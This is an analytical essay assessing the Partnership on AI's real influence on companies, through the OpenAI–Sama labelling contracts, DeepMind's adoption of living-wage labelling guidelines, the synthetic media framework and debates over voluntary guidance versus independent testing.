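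Access Now's two complaints need separate answers, because PAI's silence on a facial recognition ban doesn't show that it had no influence. PAI works by seeking agreement among its members, which in 2020 included Amazon and Microsoft, both sellers of facial recognition, and the ACLU, which campaigned for bans on it. They were never going to agree on a ban, but PAI could still have persuaded Amazon, for example, to test its software more carefully.

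PAI's silence on whether anyone should use facial recognition suggests a limit on what it will ask of its members. It had taken firm positions on other subjects, and opposed the use of algorithms to assess defendants before trial. Lyons said that PAI decided case by case where it could have the most impact, but a sceptic might reply that its founders sold facial recognition. Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales of it to police in June 2020, but they did so during mass protests, when PAI had no position on its use.

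The complaint about influence is close to a charge of ethics washing, which means using ethical-sounding activity to improve a company's reputation without changing its conduct. Lyons acknowledged to VentureBeat in 2019 that people might see PAI as "a fig leaf for industry", but said that companies could not veto its work and that AI researchers, not corporate communications departments, had founded it. She also expected companies to feel compelled to follow standards they had helped to set. PAI's work on data labelling is the best test of that prediction.

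### OpenAI's contracts with Sama

OpenAI's representatives attended PAI's workshops on buying data labelling. In November 2021, a few months after PAI published the resulting guidance, OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages of text to Sama, a labelling company with workers in Kenya. Sama was probably a Partner at the time too, because PAI listed it both before and after 2021.

Perrigo (2023) described the project in the TIME article *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, drawing on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviews with four of the workers. OpenAI wanted a filter to stop ChatGPT from producing violent, hateful or sexually abusive text. To train it, about three dozen Sama employees read and labelled such text, some of which described child abuse, torture and murder. All four interviewees said the work had scarred them mentally.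 The companies disputed several details.

| | Perrigo's findings | The companies' replies |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay after tax | About $1.32 to $2 | Sama: $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250, according to three workers | Sama: 70. OpenAI: it set no productivity targets |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful, according to all four workers | Sama: individual and group sessions, available at any time |

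OpenAI added that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. OpenAI had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit material.

PAI recommends that clients ensure workers earn a local living wage. Perrigo gives no living wage for Nairobi, but reports that the minimum wage for a receptionist there was $1.52 an hour. Even by Sama's account, the lowest pay was below this, although the pay figure may be after tax and the minimum before tax. Some workers therefore probably earned less than PAI recommended.

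OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, between six and nine times what the workers took home. Sama said the rate also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders. The gap shows a problem with PAI's advice. A client using a crowdsourcing platform can raise workers' pay by paying more per task, but one that hires a company like Sama can pay generously and still not know what the workers receive, unless it asks or writes their pay into the contract.

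Sama cancelled the work in February 2022, eight months early. It said it did so because OpenAI had asked it, in a separate pilot, to collect images, including some in illegal categories. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse. But Sama employees said managers had told them the reason was an earlier TIME article about Sama's work for Facebook. Three days after that article appeared, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the company would wind down its work for OpenAI. Neither explanation involves PAI. Most of the workers moved to lower-paid projects and others lost their jobs, so the cancellation did not clearly benefit them.

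OpenAI belonged to PAI and attended the workshops, but in this case it did not check that its supplier followed the advice, which counts against Lyons's prediction. The case does not prove that PAI had no influence on OpenAI, because it involved one project, worth at most $200,000, that began only five months after the guidance was published. OpenAI may have bought other labelling on better terms.

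Outside scrutiny seems to have had more effect on Sama. Fairwork (2023), a research project that rates working conditions, assessed the company for the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental body separate from PAI. Fairwork reported shortcomings, but also substantial improvements that Sama made during the assessment. Fairwork is describing its own success, so its account needs some caution too. But it assessed the workers' conditions directly, whereas PAI had been advising their employer's customers.

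### What DeepMind adopted

The Partnership on AI's *Developing Guidance for Responsible Data Enrichment Sourcing* shows that PAI had been looking for companies to pilot its guidance since the workshops. DeepMind, one of PAI's founders, was the first to work with it. Jindal (2022) gives PAI's account of this work in *Implementing Responsible Data Enrichment Practices at an AI Developer*.

DeepMind already had an ethics committee for research on human participants. Its rules assumed that people could leave a study freely and that their pay did not depend on completing a task successfully. DeepMind was using more paid data labellers, whose work did not fit these assumptions. Its responsible development team wanted a separate standard, found none in general use, and turned to PAI's 2021 paper.

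Together they reduced the paper to two pages of guidelines, which ask researchers to:

1. choose a suitable payment model and pay every worker more than the local living wage;
2. run a pilot before the main project;
3. identify suitable workers for the task;
4. provide instructions or training materials that they have checked;
5. set up regular ways to communicate with workers.

They also made a checklist for good instructions, a table comparing suppliers and a spreadsheet of living wages. After two research teams tried the new process, DeepMind introduced it across the organisation. A team that wants to hire data labellers now submits its plan to reviewers from several departments, including legal and security, and must change anything that departs from the guidelines or give a strong reason for keeping it. DeepMind allows no exceptions on paying a living wage or giving workers a way to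 contact researchers. It also banned rejecting work in bulk without giving a reason, and promised to pay workers for their time unless there was clear evidence of fraud.

DeepMind changed its rules, and the new rules can be traced to a PAI paper from 2021, which is the kind of change PAI's fourth goal calls for. DeepMind confirmed the adoption in its own words in the OECD's *Implementing Responsible Data Enrichment Practices at an AI Developer* (2023), an entry in an international catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. The change came about a year later than Lyons had hoped, but that is not long for a large organisation.

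The evidence is much weaker on whether workers benefited. Jindal interviewed and surveyed the researchers who used the process, and they were generally positive, but she writes that the ultimate effect on workers is difficult to assess immediately. She also says that PAI "is not positioned to audit AI practitioners", so readers depend on what DeepMind and PAI report. Even a conscientious researcher could underpay people, because some platforms reveal only a worker's country. DeepMind then uses a national average, which may be too low for an expensive city. PAI said in *PAI and DeepMind Collaborate to Develop Tools for Sourcing Enriched Data Responsibly* that it planned to gather feedback from workers on their experience.

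DeepMind was also unusually receptive to PAI's guidance. It had a review process to build on and staff whose job was to look for such guidance. Some researchers worried about cost and delay, but managers decided that clear rules would save time and produce better data. PAI only had to give willing employees a standard they could use. Without it, they might have written a weaker one or taken longer.

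It is unclear how many other companies have adopted the guidelines. *AI Ethics*, a personal blog post from 2025 or later, reports that PAI's website names only Google DeepMind as having done so. The post is a weak source, and companies can use guidance without announcing it, but PAI has good reason to publicise any other adoption it knows about.

PAI's *Transparency Template* (2024) addresses the problem that the Sama case exposed. A development team that fills it in must explain how it sets workers' pay, whether that pay exceeds a living wage, and whether it covers time spent on training and reading instructions. If OpenAI's team had filled in such a template in 2021, it would have had to find out what Sama's employees earned. PAI released the template alongside guidance on dealing with suppliers, and both are voluntary.

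### What became of the other 2021 projects

In the 2021 report, PAI said it was still developing its shared prosperity targets on jobs. In 2023 it published the Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity. According to PAI's *Responsible AI Starts with the Data Supply Chain*, these contain a method for assessing a system's effects on jobs and recommendations for the field. The guidelines appear to have replaced the targets. If so, PAI gave up something useful, because outsiders can see whether a company has missed a public target, while a company that assesses its own product can keep the result private.

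It is unclear what happened to ABOUT ML's planned pilots, but PAI has continued to work on documentation. In 2025 it published a progress report on how providers of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT, document their models' effects after release. PAI says that the report examines how providers put documentation into practice and what gets in their way, and that a report from NIST, the US standards agency, cited it. Examining what companies do is closer to the public reporting on progress that Finlay's plan had promised than PAI's work in 2021, which mainly told companies what to document.

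Another of PAI's 2025 reports, on workers and transparency, is less encouraging. Four years after publishing its papers on jobs and data labelling, PAI concluded that efforts to make AI more transparent "largely omit impacts on workers". It recommended that disclosures cover workers and that workers help prepare them. The finding means that PAI's early work had not made such disclosure normal. But it covers the field as a whole, so some Partners may have done better, and a company can treat workers well without publishing anything about it.

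PAI has better evidence for a later project, its framework for synthetic media (images, video and audio that AI generates or substantially alters). The framework offers voluntary guidance on consent, disclosure, and responsible and harmful uses to organisations that build the tools or create or distribute the content. Eighteen supporters submitted case studies of how they had dealt with particular problems. The BBC, for instance, described using face swapping to hide interviewees' identities. The last round of case studies came from Google and the nonprofits Meedan and Code for Africa.

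These case studies are much more specific than the 2021 report's references to unnamed town halls. They identify the organisation and the decision, so other people can question them. But the organisations wrote about themselves and probably chose examples that reflected well on them. A case study may also describe something the organisation would have done anyway. To show that the framework made the difference, PAI would need to know what each organisation did before signing up, or compare it with similar organisations that didn't sign up.

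### What the participants thought of voluntary guidance

The fullest account of how people involved in PAI's projects see its influence is *Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025), written by a member of PAI's staff. It reports interviews with 23 people about the governance of synthetic media. Thirteen worked for organisations that had taken part in the framework or in PAI's oversight of the Deepfake Detection Challenge, the competition Lyons had cited in 2020. Seven of these were from industry, three from civil society and three from the media. The other ten were policymakers in North America and Europe.

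Many interviewees thought voluntary guidance was useful preparation for regulation. It can bring organisations closer to agreement and lets them try out a rule before legislators adopt it. One civil society participant valued PAI's independence but noted that PAI is "ultimately financially interested in Facebook being happy". This person thought PAI had "just enough distance" from the companies, because it would lose its purpose if it did too much for them.

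Interviewees were more doubtful that voluntary guidance changes conduct by itself. An industry participant who had worked on voluntary commitments said they "are not effective at motivating action of any kind", though they help reveal what the signatories want. A policymaker said companies love NIST's standards because nobody enforces them. Interviewees from every sector also said commercial incentives affect which measures companies put into practice. Some thought personal trust could get around this, and said it can develop when people from rival institutions work together early and stop merely defending their employers' positions.

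The Deepfake Detection Challenge also looks less impressive in participants' accounts than in Lyons's. One media participant came to think that deploying deepfake detectors at all would be unethical, and a civil society participant was surprised by how little detection had improved since the challenge. Learning about the technology's limits could have stopped an organisation from relying on a bad tool, but that is a different benefit from persuading Facebook to change its policies.

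Leibowicz works full time at PAI and led both projects. She did the research for her Oxford doctorate, in her own time and without editorial control by PAI, and she acknowledges the risk of it reading like publicity for her employer. People who had joined PAI's projects were also likely to believe in them, and several others declined to be interviewed because of constraints from their employers. These biases mostly favour PAI, so the critical remarks are more credible than the praise. Interviews can show what participants believe about voluntary guidance, but not how often companies follow it.

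Caribou Digital (2022), a consultancy, evaluated a different programme on the ethics and governance of AI by reading more than 200 of its documents, surveying grantees and conducting 30 interviews. It looked for changes in industry practice, among other effects. An outside evaluator could learn more about PAI's effects through a similar study, by asking product managers and labelling companies what they had changed since 2021 and comparing their answers with contracts and internal policies.

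### Finlay's call for common rules

By September 2026, Finlay was asking for more than voluntary guidance. That July, she and Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, had jointly led the work on safe and trustworthy AI at a United Nations dialogue in Geneva. In a commentary for Fortune, they wrote that the world needs common rules. They argued that developers should publish their safety protocols and release new AI systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds for what the systems can do. They also called for clear monitoring and reporting of incidents after release.

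Compulsory independent testing would go well beyond what PAI asked of companies in 2021. DeepMind could choose whether to adopt the labelling guidelines, and OpenAI could attend the workshops without checking what its supplier paid. If governments required testing, companies could not opt out like this. Someone would need the power to inspect their systems and delay releases, and PAI has no such power over its Partners.

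But Finlay still sees a use for voluntary guidance. She and Bogantes Zamora want the United Nations to build a common baseline for safety from existing frameworks, including two voluntary ones, the G7's code of conduct for AI developers and the safety commitments that companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. They therefore treat voluntary guidance, much as Leibowicz's interviewees did, as a source of tested material for later rules. Their proposal also fits PAI's aim, adopted in 2021, of encouraging public policy. But a commentary does not commit PAI's Partners, and the Partners that develop AI would be the ones tested.

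Independent testing could repeat some of PAI's own difficulties. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a PAI Partner, warned in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. If developers choose and pay their own assessors, for example, the assessors will have a reason to please them.
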